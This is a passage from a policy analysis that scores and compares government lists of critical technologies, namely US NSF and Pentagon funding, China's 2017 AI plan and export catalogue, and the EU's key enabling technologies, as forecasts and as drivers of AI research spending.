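The authorised amounts and the 2024 figure are from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026), and the 2025 figure is from the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). The 2023 figure is the foundation's estimate at the time and includes emergency money. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act*, Congress gave the foundation over $1 billion in supplementary funds that year, partly to get the directorate started, and could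 not do so again in 2024. For 2026 Congress gave the whole foundation $8.75 billion, less than half of the $17.8 billion it had authorised.

Presidents also requested less than the full amounts. President Biden, who had signed the act, requested $1.2 billion for the directorate in 2024, about a third of the authorised sum (Office of Management and Budget). President Trump requested $350 million for both 2026 and 2027. Even ITIF's *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF's TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive* (2025) recommended $1 billion for the coming year, roughly a quarter of the target.

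This shortfall is weak evidence about the quality of the list. The Congressional Research Service notes that laws of 2002, 2007 and 2010 also authorised large increases for the foundation, and that appropriations fell short each time. Congress seems to find it easier to agree on which technologies matter than on what to cut or tax to pay for them. The focus areas shaped how the directorate spent its money but did not secure its funding.

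### Listed technologies that lost money

The 2026 budget request allows a better test because it treats technologies from the same list very differently. The White House proposed cutting the foundation's total budget by 57%. The table uses Congressional Research Service figures to compare the White House's proposals for six of the listed technologies with 2024 spending.

| Technology | Request for 2026, millions of dollars | Change from 2024 |
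|---|---|---|
| AI | 655.2 | +3.1% |
| Quantum information science | 231.2 | +0.4% |
| Biotechnology | 248.6 | −29.7% |
| Microelectronics and semiconductors | 65.8 | −53.9% |
| Advanced wireless | 59.5 | −58.5% |
| Advanced manufacturing | 110.1 | −64.6% |

The last three would have done about as badly as the foundation as a whole, so being listed in the act gave them almost no protection. AI and quantum technology kept their money because the administration favoured them, which it could have done without any list.

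Congress rejected most of these cuts, so the figures show what the White House wanted rather than what researchers received. The White House tried again in the National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), which contains the same amount for AI out of a regular budget of $3.96 billion. AI would receive about 17% of the foundation's money, compared with 7% in 2024.

Two details make AI's position look less secure. The National Science Foundation's breakdown for 2024 shows that only $72 million of its $636 million for AI went through the technology directorate. More than half went through the older computer science directorate, which the focus areas do not govern in the same way. The amount also depends on what counts as AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) has a narrower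 category for work that is mainly about AI, and the foundation's figure in that category falls from $550 million in 2024 to $412 million in the 2026 request. The foundation apparently kept its AI total steady by counting more work in other fields that uses or supports AI, which agencies have a reason to do when officials protect spending under that label.

### What the government spends on AI research

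The federal government began reporting its total spending on AI research with the budget request for 2020, after an executive order required a standard way of counting it. That first request was for just under $1 billion and left out defence. NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research, includes defence agencies in its later totals, so much of the apparent growth comes from including them.

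The table gives two official series in millions of dollars. The first covers all AI research, including robotics and data projects with a substantial AI component. The second covers only work that is mainly about AI. The agencies revised their figures between the two publications, so the columns should not be combined.

| Fiscal year | All AI research | Mainly AI, later series |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,122 (actual) | – |
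| 2024 | 2,978 (enacted) | 2,237 (actual) |
| 2025 | 3,316 (requested) | 2,357 (estimated) |
| 2026 | – | 1,834 (requested) |

Total spending fell by 5% from 2023 to 2024, although ChatGPT had come out shortly after fiscal 2023 began and AI had been on the White House list since 2020. The White House's 2026 request for work mainly about AI was 22% below the 2025 estimate. It planned deeper cuts to other computing research, so AI's share of federal computing research would have risen from 20% to 23%. Including AI-related work in other fields, the 2026 AI request totaled $2.8 billion.

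These budgets can't show whether the White House shifted research money by adding "foundation models" to the list in 2024. They divide spending into broad fields such as AI, robotics and cybersecurity, which do not match the AI subfields on the list. To find out whether a new subfield had attracted money, an official would have to read individual grants.

### The Pentagon goes from 14 areas to six

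The Pentagon has kept its own list of critical technology areas alongside the White House's. The February 2022 version had 14 areas, including "trusted AI and autonomy". On 17 November 2025, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replaced it with a list of six. MeriTalk lists them as applied AI, biomanufacturing, contested logistics (supplying troops under attack), quantum and battlefield information dominance, scaled directed energy, and scaled hypersonics.

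Michael thought that 14 areas were too many to guide anyone. The shorter list was meant to deliver working capabilities within three years, according to Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics* (2025). The White House list has a different purpose and also covers techniques that may take a decade to mature. The shorter list's new wording reflects its three-year aim. "Applied" AI suggests putting existing models to use, and "scaled" suggests producing lasers and missiles in quantity.

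The dropped headings include microelectronics, space technology, advanced materials and renewable energy. Officials said they would merge overlapping programmes and steer funding towards the six areas, according to the University of Arizona's *War Department refocuses on AI, hypersonics and directed energy* (2025). It is hard to tell how much funding the dropped areas lost, because the Pentagon organises its budget by programme and military service rather than by critical technology area.

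In the request for 2026, DARPA's budget for electronics rose from $731 million to $1,001 million, while AI fell from $324 million to $242 million. Six months after the White House published that request, the Pentagon's new list dropped microelectronics and kept AI. The list cannot have caused the earlier request, but the contrast shows that a research agency's spending and its department's list can move in opposite directions. The 1991 plan had a similar pattern, with more money for computing and less for machine intelligence.

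Semiconductors and space technology still have official support after leaving the Pentagon's list, since both are on the White House list of August 2026. Any later change in their defence budgets will be hard to interpret. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports that the 2027 request would cut basic defence research in general while raising total defence spending by 42%, so a dropped area could lose money that year simply because it depends on basic research.

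### AI that the government leaves to companies

*Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, the memorandum that guides agencies' proposals for fiscal 2028, came out on 21 July 2026, four weeks before the latest White House list. In it, Kratsios and Vought (2026) ask agencies to avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". They want the government to pay for work that companies are unlikely to do on their own.

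Most of that work applies AI to science. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is supposed to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Kratsios and Vought recommend foundation models for particular sciences, large public datasets, and laboratories in which an AI system proposes an experiment, runs it, interprets the result and plans the next one. They also want agencies to preserve the results of failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish. A model trained only on successful recipes for a new material, for example, has little data on which recipes fail.

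The emphasis had shifted in ten months. The previous year's memorandum, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), had put AI first among the areas for federal investment. The National Science Foundation cites that memorandum in its 2027 budget request as the basis for reorganising its spending. This is better evidence of influence than any for the White House list, though the request came from the same administration and might have been much the same without the memorandum.

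The newer guidance also means that the government may have decided not to fund a listed technology. Large language models are on the August 2026 list, but they are the clearest example of a subfield with abundant private capital. An agency could follow both the list and the guidance by funding a model of plasma in fusion reactors and leaving chatbots to companies.

### Thirty-seven private dollars for each public one

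Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at about $109 billion in 2024, roughly 37 times the $3 billion or so that federal agencies had for AI research that year. The comparison is rough because private investment also pays for salespeople, offices and computers that serve customers. The Stanford figure also leaves out what companies such as Google spend on AI from their own revenue, and the public total omits secret programmes.

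If Congress doubled federal funding for AI research because AI was on the list, the extra $3 billion would add less than 3% to the private total. In the early 1990s, when the Commerce Department studied the industry, the federal government paid for about three quarters of American AI research, so a list that redirected that money could have changed the direction of the whole field. Today a list is unlikely to do this through grants, except in subjects that companies neglect.

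Small sums can still matter if they attract larger ones. The National Science Foundation reports that an initial $135 million for nine regional technology centres drew more than $1.5 billion in matching commitments, or about $11 for each federal dollar. But the partners may not deliver all of that money, and some would probably have invested anyway. Public money also pays for early research long before investors are interested. The effects of that research could take decades to appear, so one year's total doesn't measure them.

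The government can also buy equipment that universities could not afford. The White House's 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers alongside a 10% cut to non-defence research, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026). Scientists in many fields could use these machines, so money for "AI" may benefit chemistry more than it does AI research.

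### A pilot study of critical technologies

The National Science Foundation funded a serious attempt to replace expert opinion with data, a year-long pilot by the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment. The pilot cost nearly $4 million and ended with a report in October 2023. A team from 13 universities studied AI, semiconductors, biopharmaceuticals, and energy and critical materials (Hall 2023, *New report identifies pathways to strengthen U.S. competitiveness in key technology areas*).

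The researchers tried out ways of measuring how mature a technology is, how fast it is improving, and what it would be worth to the country. They also looked for ways to compare American capabilities with those of other countries and to show how one investment might serve several national goals. For AI, such an assessment might combine data on what models can do, which jobs they could change, and where the leading researchers work. Officials could then ask what another $100 million would achieve in each subfield, which they can't work out from the White House list or the act's focus areas.

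The pilot mainly showed that such assessments are feasible, but that the data and tools to do them routinely did not yet exist. It tested methods rather than ranking AI subfields, so nobody can score it as a forecast, unlike the Pentagon's 1991 milestones.

The foundation took up the idea in summer 2023, when it launched a programme called Assessing and Predicting Technology Outcomes, which is meant to use new data and machine learning to forecast the results of technology investments. But the White House compiled its February 2024 list, four months after the pilot's report, from agencies' nominations as usual, and it does not explain how it chose the entries for 2026. Kratsios and Vought now ask agencies to compare their grants with "gap maps" of unsolved problems and to study which ways of funding research work best. These requests resemble the network's proposal, though Kratsios and Vought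 do not mention it.

The pilot was cheap compared with the spending it might improve. It cost $4 million, while federal agencies spend about $200 billion a year on research and development.

### Did the lists cause the spending?

A rise in spending after a listing is weak evidence that the listing caused it, because officials tend to list technologies they already want to fund. In February 2020, eight months before the first White House list, the president asked Congress to nearly double federal spending on AI research. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump budget includes big gains for AI, quantum computing* reports that the request would have raised the National Science Foundation's AI budget from about $500 million to $850 million, and DARPA's from $50 million to $249 million. The request did not guarantee the money, and the foundation was still spending only $636 million on AI in 2024.

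The foundation likewise created its technology directorate early in 2022, months before Congress passed the act with the ten focus areas. Both grew out of concern about competition with China. The act probably still had some effect, because within months of passing it Congress provided emergency money for 2023, some of it specifically for the directorate. This is the best example of a list bringing in research money, but the act also created programmes and set spending targets, so the list was only part of the reason for the money.

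A fair test would compare listed technologies with similar unlisted ones. If spending rose by 30% on the listed group and 20% on the other, listing could explain at most about 10 percentage points of the rise, and less if officials had picked technologies that were already growing faster. The list of August 2026 allows such a comparison, because the White House removed some entries, such as data centres, and kept others. The president's budget request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027, will be the first since that list. But Kratsios and Vought had already named AI, quantum technology, semiconductors and several other listed areas as priorities in a July memorandum, so a rise in funding for those areas could come from the memorandum rather than the list.

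## China's AI plan of 2017 and its export catalogue

American officials have usually published a list and left agencies and Congress to decide how to act on it. In China, a list of technologies is normally part of a plan that also sets targets and assigns tasks to ministries. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan divides AI into subfields, sets output targets in yuan for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and puts a new office in the science ministry in charge of the work.

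The plan's targets make it easier to score as a forecast than the White House lists. But the targets are also instructions, and officials who must meet a target may be able to influence how it is measured.

### AI in the plans before and after 2017

The government's science plan for 2006 to 2020 had no separate entry for AI; the nearest were "intelligent perception" and "intelligent service robots". AI entered the general five-year plan in March 2016 as one of several emerging software technologies. Two months later, four government departments issued a three-year AI plan, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. They hoped for an AI market of around 100 billion yuan by 2018. The Internet Society of China put the actual figure at 33.9 billion, about a third of the target,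 according to Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019).

The five-year plan of March 2021 put "new-generation AI" first among seven frontier fields. The legislature adopted the next plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that this plan was the first since the current kind of AI became popular and since American controls on advanced chips began. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce counted more than 50 mentions of AI in the draft.

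The government's emphasis has also changed. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the new plan prioritizes spreading AI through the economy rather than focusing only on the most advanced models. The plan also promises "extraordinary measures" in AI and other advanced fields. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), said that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still worried about falling too far behind the United States.

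### Twelve subfields

China's 2017 plan still gives the fullest official breakdown of AI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists eight "basic theories" and eight "key general technologies". Four subjects appear in both groups, so there are twelve distinct subjects. The table scores them the same way it scores those in the American notice of 2018.

| Subfield | What the drafters had in mind | Position in late 2026 | Score |
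|---|---|---|---|
| Big data intelligence | Combining data with stored knowledge, with language understanding at the centre | Models trained on enormous amounts of data dominate AI | 1 |
| Cross-media computing | Working with text, pictures and sound together | Leading models do this | 1 |
| Hybrid enhanced intelligence | People and machines solving problems jointly, including through brain-machine links | AI assistants are common, but brain links are experimental | ½ |
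| Swarm intelligence | Pooling the knowledge of millions of internet users | People's ratings help to train models, but nothing exists on the planned scale | ½ |
| Autonomous unmanned systems | Self-driving vehicles, drones and robots | Driverless taxis and drones are in ordinary use | 1 |
| Advanced machine learning | Learning from few or unlabelled examples, or by trial and error | Part of all leading systems | 1 |
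| Brain-inspired computing | Chips and programs that copy the workings of the brain | Mostly research | 0 |
| Quantum intelligent computing | Faster machine learning on quantum computers | No practical use | 0 |
| Knowledge computing | Storing billions of facts and the relations between them | Used in search engines, but language models have taken over much of the work | ½ |
| Virtual reality modelling | Lifelike virtual characters and surroundings | Virtual presenters are common, but headsets are a niche product | ½ |
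| Intelligent chips | Processors for neural networks, and brain-inspired chips | The first kind is essential, the second rare | 1 |
| Natural language processing | Understanding and producing text in many languages and styles | The field of the large language models | 1 |

The total is 8 out of 12, a precision of 0.67, against 0.86 for the American notice. The four half points are debatable, so the precision could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.83. The Chinese drafters included two long-term bets, on brain-inspired and quantum computing, while the American notice mostly covered techniques that already worked, so the lower score does not mean that the Chinese drafters were worse forecasters.

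The machine learning entry includes privacy-preserving machine learning, a subfield that the White House added to its list only in 2026. The entry on cross-media computing came about six years before ordinary users could show a chatbot a photograph and ask about it.

The Chinese drafters mostly used "swarm intelligence" to mean large numbers of people cooperating over the internet. They wanted a system that could support such cooperation among tens of millions of people. Translators also render the term as mass, collective, group and crowd intelligence. The word "swarm" will make many readers think of drones, but a Chinese drone swarm would be poor evidence that this forecast had come true.

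### Whether the plan foresaw language models

The plan does not include the transformer, which is unsurprising because Google's researchers had published their paper on it only a month earlier. It also leaves out foundation models and agents, so its coverage is 0.2 to 0.4, the same as the American notice's.

The 2017 plan has some of the best early descriptions of what language models would do. It called for "data-driven cognitive computing models with natural language understanding at the core" and for programs that could understand and generate text in many styles, languages and subjects. If this counts as a forecast of large language models, it came 34 months before GPT-3 and 64 months before ChatGPT.

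The plan was less accurate about the method. It anticipated breakthroughs in grammatical logic, in symbols for words and concepts, and in the analysis of meaning. Language models succeeded without any of these by learning to predict the next piece of text. The plan did name unsupervised learning, in which a program learns from unlabelled data, as a problem to focus on, and developers train language models in a similar way. It also called for computing clusters for "large-scale training", but it did not connect these ideas with each other or with language.

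Like the Pentagon's plan of 1991, China's plan forecast abilities better than methods. Investors were already interested in chatbots when it appeared. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), which the plan's translators wrote at the time, describes investors' diaries full of meetings with chatbot start-ups.

Officials named large models only much later. The industry ministry's guide to AI standards gave them a separate layer in 2024, according to *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026). The White House list first named them the same year.

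### The goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | In step with the most advanced countries | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies and applications | A world lead in theory, technology and applications |
| Core AI industry, billion yuan | Over 150 | Over 400 | Over 1,000 |
| Related industries, billion yuan | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 | Over 10,000 |
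| Rules | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas | First AI laws and a system for assessing safety | More complete laws and norms |

The plan's goals for rules are the easiest to check. China had published principles for responsible AI by 2020 and had binding rules on recommendation systems and generative AI by 2025, but it had no general AI law. It largely met both goals, since the drafters asked only for an initial set of rules.

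The industry ministry soon added more exact goals for particular products. Its three-year action plan, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), set a target of 96% average accuracy for Chinese speech recognition by 2020, and 92% for a speaker five metres away. Few official AI forecasts are so precise, but the ministry did not specify which recordings to test on, and a program that gets 98% of a newsreader's words right may do far worse in a noisy restaurant.

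### What counts as the core AI industry

The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that China's core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is three times the output target for 2025 and already above the target for 2030. But the State Council never defined the "core" industry, and estimates of its size vary widely by source.

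Two counts of the industry's size around 2020 differ widely. A vice minister of industry put the core industry at 51 billion yuan in 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the same ministry, put the AI industry at 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, up 15.1% from the previous year (Xinhua, 2021). That growth rate implies a 2019 figure of about 263 billion yuan (303.1 ÷ 1.151), more than five times the vice minister's.

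| Who counted | Year | Billion yuan | Target for the core industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry | 2019 | 51 | 150 by 2020 |
| CAICT | 2020 | 303 | 150 by 2020 |
| CAICT | 2024 | Over 900 | 400 by 2025 |
| Industry ministry | 2025 | Over 1,200 | 400 by 2025 |
| China Center for Information Industry Development | 2025 | 4,770 | 400 by 2025 |

China's AI industry reached twice the 2020 target by CAICT's count, but by the vice minister's narrower count it would have had to almost triple in a single year to reach the target. Whether the later targets are met also depends on the definition. CAICT's total grew about 4.6-fold between 2019 and 2025. If the vice minister's count had grown equally fast, it would have reached roughly 230 billion yuan in 2025, well short of the 400 billion target.

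The last row comes from another institute of the same ministry. Ma (2026), in *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*, reports the institute's figure for the "AI core sector", which is about four times the minister's for the same year. The figure seems to cover something closer to what the State Council had called related industries. If so, China narrowly missed the 2025 target of 5 trillion yuan.

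In CAICT's breakdown for 2025, applications made up 55% of the total, foundations such as chips and computing 38%, and models and frameworks 7%, according to China Daily (2026). In the previous year's figures, phones, computers and connected cars with AI features drove the growth in applications (TechNode (2025)). Without applications, the industry would have been worth about 540 billion yuan in 2025, enough to meet the target. Models and frameworks alone were worth about 84 billion, far below the target, but counting only them is too strict because the plan also covers chips, robots and self-driving cars.

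To measure the AI industry, Zhu and colleagues, one of whom works at a research institute of the National Bureau of Statistics, propose counting certain industries in full and searching for other AI companies by keyword. Their 110 keywords include "database" and "computer programming". They also count online music, films and games as data services, so a music website could add to the AI industry without using any AI. CAICT has led the drafting of two standards to define the sector, nine years after the State Council set targets for it.

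Chinese AI probably grew faster than the drafters expected. Their targets implied growth of about 22% a year between 2020 and 2025, while CAICT's figures imply about 32%. The comparison may not hold if CAICT widened its definition of AI in those years.

### How good Chinese models are

Judging the technology goals requires comparing China with other countries. In 2020 Chinese companies were among the best at recognising speech and faces. They were behind in language, since the first Chinese models comparable to GPT-3 appeared about a year after it.

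Stanford University's AI Index has the later figures most favourable to China. It uses scores from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In May 2023 the best American model had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese one fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). By March 2026 the American lead was 2.7%, and the United Nations University quotes the index's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed".

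A percentage means little on this scale, but the points can be converted into votes. If one model leads another by d points, the share of votes it should win is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a 300-point lead gets 85% of the votes. The best models score about 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which gives 56% of the votes. Users had therefore gone from strongly preferring the American model to preferring it only slightly.

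Tests of difficult tasks show a larger gap. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, from June, matches an American model from the previous December.

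Part of the disagreement may come from published tests, because developers can train their models to do well on them. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. The testing company Artificial Analysis then revised its index and kept many of the questions secret. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reports that the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. The company had also changed the tasks, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase.

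China probably met its goal for 2025, because the State Council asked for a world lead only in "some technologies and applications". Chinese companies led in small drones by then, and factories in China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots. The goal for 2030 has no such qualification, and on the evidence of late 2026 China would miss it in language models, where it was about half a year behind.

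### The lead in open-weight models

Chinese companies lead in models that anyone can download. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro shared first place among open-weight models with 54 points each, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The best closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 60.

In July Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one test of website programming. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship in Arena's text ranking at 40% lower cost. But Chinese models are no longer always cheap. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of K3's output, compared with $4 for K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

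The State Council's plan partly anticipated open-source AI. "Open-source and open" was one of its four basic principles, and the drafters wanted shared software platforms, data and tools. They did not foresee that companies would give away finished models that had cost millions to train. The American company Meta set that example when it released the weights of its Llama models in 2023.

Commercial reasons explain most of what followed. A little-known Chinese company can win foreign users quickly if they can download its model for free. Customers who would not send their data to a Chinese server can run the model on their own machines. This also means that users supply the computing power, which helps a developer that cannot buy enough advanced chips. Competition within China matters too. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three leading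 companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Once several of these Chinese companies publish their weights, the others find it harder to charge for their models.

A lead in downloads doesn't establish a lead in use. Dax Raad, a founder of the software company OpenCode, looked at one day's DeepSeek traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. Raad estimated that a single rack of Nvidia servers, costing $6 million to $7 million, could have handled nearly all of it (VnExpress). OpenRouter handles only part of the market's traffic, and nobody can count how often people run downloaded models on their own computers.

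### Whether the plan moved money

The plan has no budget. The State Council told ministries to make full use of existing funds and to use public money to guide private investment. The plan arranged research as "1 + N", with one new AI megaproject and a number of existing programmes that would do more AI work.

Direct research spending seems to have been modest at first. In a 2019 study for CSET, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated that the Chinese government spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research, including defence research, in 2018. Many American commentators had assumed it was spending tens of billions.

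Much more money came through government guidance funds, which local officials use to invest public and private money in companies. Other CSET researchers counted 1,741 such funds across all industries by early 2020, which had raised less than half of their combined target of 11 trillion yuan. The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that government funds invested about $184 billion in Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That total includes investments from before the 2017 plan, so it does not show how much the plan added.

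The funds spread their money across the country more evenly than private investors did, but five regions, including Beijing and Guangdong, still account for more than 80% of the AI industry by CAICT's count. This suggests that much of the investment elsewhere has produced little so far, though local officials may have cared more about jobs than about leading the world in AI.

The clearest sign of waste is in data centres. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese news outlets, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity stood unused. Local governments had approved data centres in a hurry after ChatGPT appeared, often far from any customer. Leading developers complained of a chip shortage at the same time, because the idle chips were often the wrong kind or in the wrong place.

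There are also successes, such as Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2. It grew out of Tsinghua, a public university, and investors backed by the city of Hangzhou put more than 1 billion yuan into it in 2025. CAISI puts its market value at $65 billion in July 2026, but its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. Investors have done well, but the business is still unproven.

### The national AI team

The science ministry also named individual companies, which the Stockholm School of Economics (2022) describes as a "national AI team". In November 2017 it assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. It added SenseTime for computer vision in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019. Each company was supposed to build an open platform that smaller companies could use.

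The ministry's choice of champions was also a forecast, and its results were mixed. Baidu now runs driverless taxis in many Chinese cities. Alibaba and Xiaomi became leading developers of open-weight models, but the ministry had chosen Alibaba for smart cities and Xiaomi for smart homes. It did not assign language models to any company on the team. DeepSeek, which a hedge fund financed, and Moonshot were founded in 2023.

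The ministry was therefore better at picking strong companies than at predicting what they would be good at. Picking them was fairly easy, since most of the fifteen were already large. The team may have done some harm if it drew money away from newcomers, but DeepSeek and Moonshot succeeded without being on it.

Private investors spent $285.9 billion on AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to China Internet Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier on a twenty-third of the private money, but planning may not be the whole reason. State funds and companies' own spending narrow the difference in total spending, and developers who follow save money because they can see which methods have worked for the leaders.

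### A catalogue of techniques that need permission

China's other important list is a catalogue, kept by the commerce and science ministries, of technologies that companies may not export at all or may export only with a licence. It has no targets. The ministries published it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, when it had 33 prohibited and 117 restricted entries, according to Global Law Office (2020). To export a restricted technology, a company needs approval before serious negotiations begin and a licence once it has signed a contract.

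The next revision, on 28 August 2020, was the first to restrict AI techniques by name. The ministries removed nine entries, added 23 and changed 21 (Steptoe). The changes to "information processing technologies" covered, among other things:

- speech synthesis, and programs that evaluate a person's speech
- interactive interfaces that use AI
- recognition of scanned and photographed material
- personalised recommendation based on data analysis

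Slator's *China Bans Export of Certain Language Technologies* reports that the catalogue also covers text prediction, the design and labelling of speech recordings, and programs that correct Chinese and English essays. Several of these are tools for schools, a market in which Chinese companies were strong. The ministries apparently chose technologies that China was already good at, while the 2017 plan had set out its goals.

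The catalogue's selection of AI technologies is narrower than the Commerce Department's eleven AI entries of 2018, and its restrictions took effect at once. They could not stop foreigners from developing the same techniques, and by late 2026 any good language model could correct an essay.

### TikTok

The entry on personalised recommendation mattered most because of TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok's success depends on a program that uses what a person has watched to estimate which video will hold their attention next. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell the app's American business, and two weeks later the ministries published the new catalogue.

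The catalogue does not mention TikTok, but CSET notes that the state news agency Xinhua linked two of the additions to the app. According to White & Case, the commerce ministry denied that the sale was the reason for the changes. Deloitte (2020) explains them as a response to twelve years of technical development. The ministries can hardly have made all 53 changes, in 17 sectors, because of one app, but the timing makes it likely that they had TikTok in mind when they wrote the entry on recommendation.

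ByteDance quickly announced that it would obey the new rules, so a buyer could no longer be sure of getting the program that made TikTok valuable. Within three days, Feng, Qu and Lee reported experts' warnings that the sale had become more uncertain. ByteDance rejected Microsoft's offer in September. TikTok's survival also depended on American courts, which blocked a separate order that would have banned the app, and on President Biden, who revoked that ban in 2021. The order to sell stayed formally in force, but the government did not enforce it while ByteDance's lawsuit against it was on hold.

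The entry became important again after Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell its American business. In January 2026 ByteDance and a group of mostly American investors completed a joint venture for that business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Chinese officials had said that the deal could include licensing the recommendation program, and the venture was to retrain it on American users' data. The catalogue entry gave the Chinese government a say over the sale of a business in another country, which no American list of AI techniques has done.

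The entry deserves little credit as a forecast, because TikTok had hundreds of millions of users by 2020 and the value of its recommendations was obvious.

### The revisions since 2020

The ministries have revised the catalogue more often since then. In December 2023 they cut it from 164 entries to 134 and tightened the rules on rare-earth processing. In July 2025 they added methods of making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* interprets this addition as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in them.

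The AI entries are worded broadly enough that officials can apply them to newer products. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company founded by Chinese developers, complied with technology export rules. An agent that people instruct in ordinary language could well count as an "interactive interface".

Neither revision added large language models, the field in which Chinese companies had meanwhile attracted the most attention abroad. A Chinese company may need a licence to sell a foreign school a program that marks pronunciation. Z.ai, by contrast, published the weights of its large language model GLM-5.2 online, and CAISI, a US government agency, downloaded them and tested the model on its own servers.

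## Lists in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

The European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia have used their technology lists to steer research money, advise investors and, increasingly, decide which investments need official review. Unlike China, they have not attached output targets to their lists. Their AI entries are broad, so they contain fewer forecasts to score than the American and Chinese documents, but European and British officials explained more about how they chose the entries.

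### A European list without AI

In September 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a list of "key enabling technologies", meaning technologies that make new products possible in many industries. Its *Preparing for our future* (2009) names nanotechnology, micro- and nanoelectronics, photonics (the use of light), advanced materials and biotechnology, but not AI. It also describes advanced manufacturing as important to these five, and the Commission later counted it as the sixth.

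The Commission expected industries worldwide to change substantially within five to ten years. It thought that many of the goods and services of 2020 were still unknown, and that these technologies would be the main force behind them. Semiconductors were a good choice, since nearly every digital product of 2020 needed them. But smartphone apps, cloud computing and online video depended just as much on software, which the Commission had left out because, as a footnote explained, separate EU initiatives already supported software and communications. AI was missing partly because of how the Commission had divided up its work, so its absence is weaker evidence of bad foresight than it first appears.

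The German think tank cep objected to the whole exercise, arguing that officials could not have the knowledge needed to choose the right technologies and that support for products close to market would distort competition.

The list had a considerable effect on spending. The EU structured the industrial technologies section of Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, around the list. The European Investment Bank lent €11.8 billion for projects in the listed fields between 2013 and 2016, and 65% of EU regions prioritised at least one of the six. AI researchers could still apply for funding under Horizon 2020's calls for computing and robotics, but regional officials who worked from the list had no particular reason to consider AI.

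It is harder to tell whether the money achieved much. Products based on the six technologies rose from 16% of EU production in 2003 to 19% in 2013. Most of that decade came before the list, and all of it before Horizon 2020, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of either.

### The proposal of 2018

An independent expert group recommended adding AI to the list in April 2018. Its report, the European Commission's *Re-finding Industry* (2018), keeps the six existing technologies but merges four of them into two broader groups and widens biotechnology to life sciences. It also adds two technologies: AI, and digital security and connectivity. Merrifield (2018) wrote in *We want to end the de-industrialisation of Europe*, an interview with the group's chairman, Jürgen Rüttgers, that the change would make AI a policy priority in the next research programme.

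The report's case for AI is brief. The group wrote that Europe had considerable strengths in AI, and in some cases global leadership, but gave no figures. It added that China, South Korea and the United States had already identified the new fields as strategic, citing the industrial strategy Made in China 2025 for China. However, the group's footnote lists the ten industries in that strategy, and they do not include AI by name. The closest are next-generation information technology and robotics.

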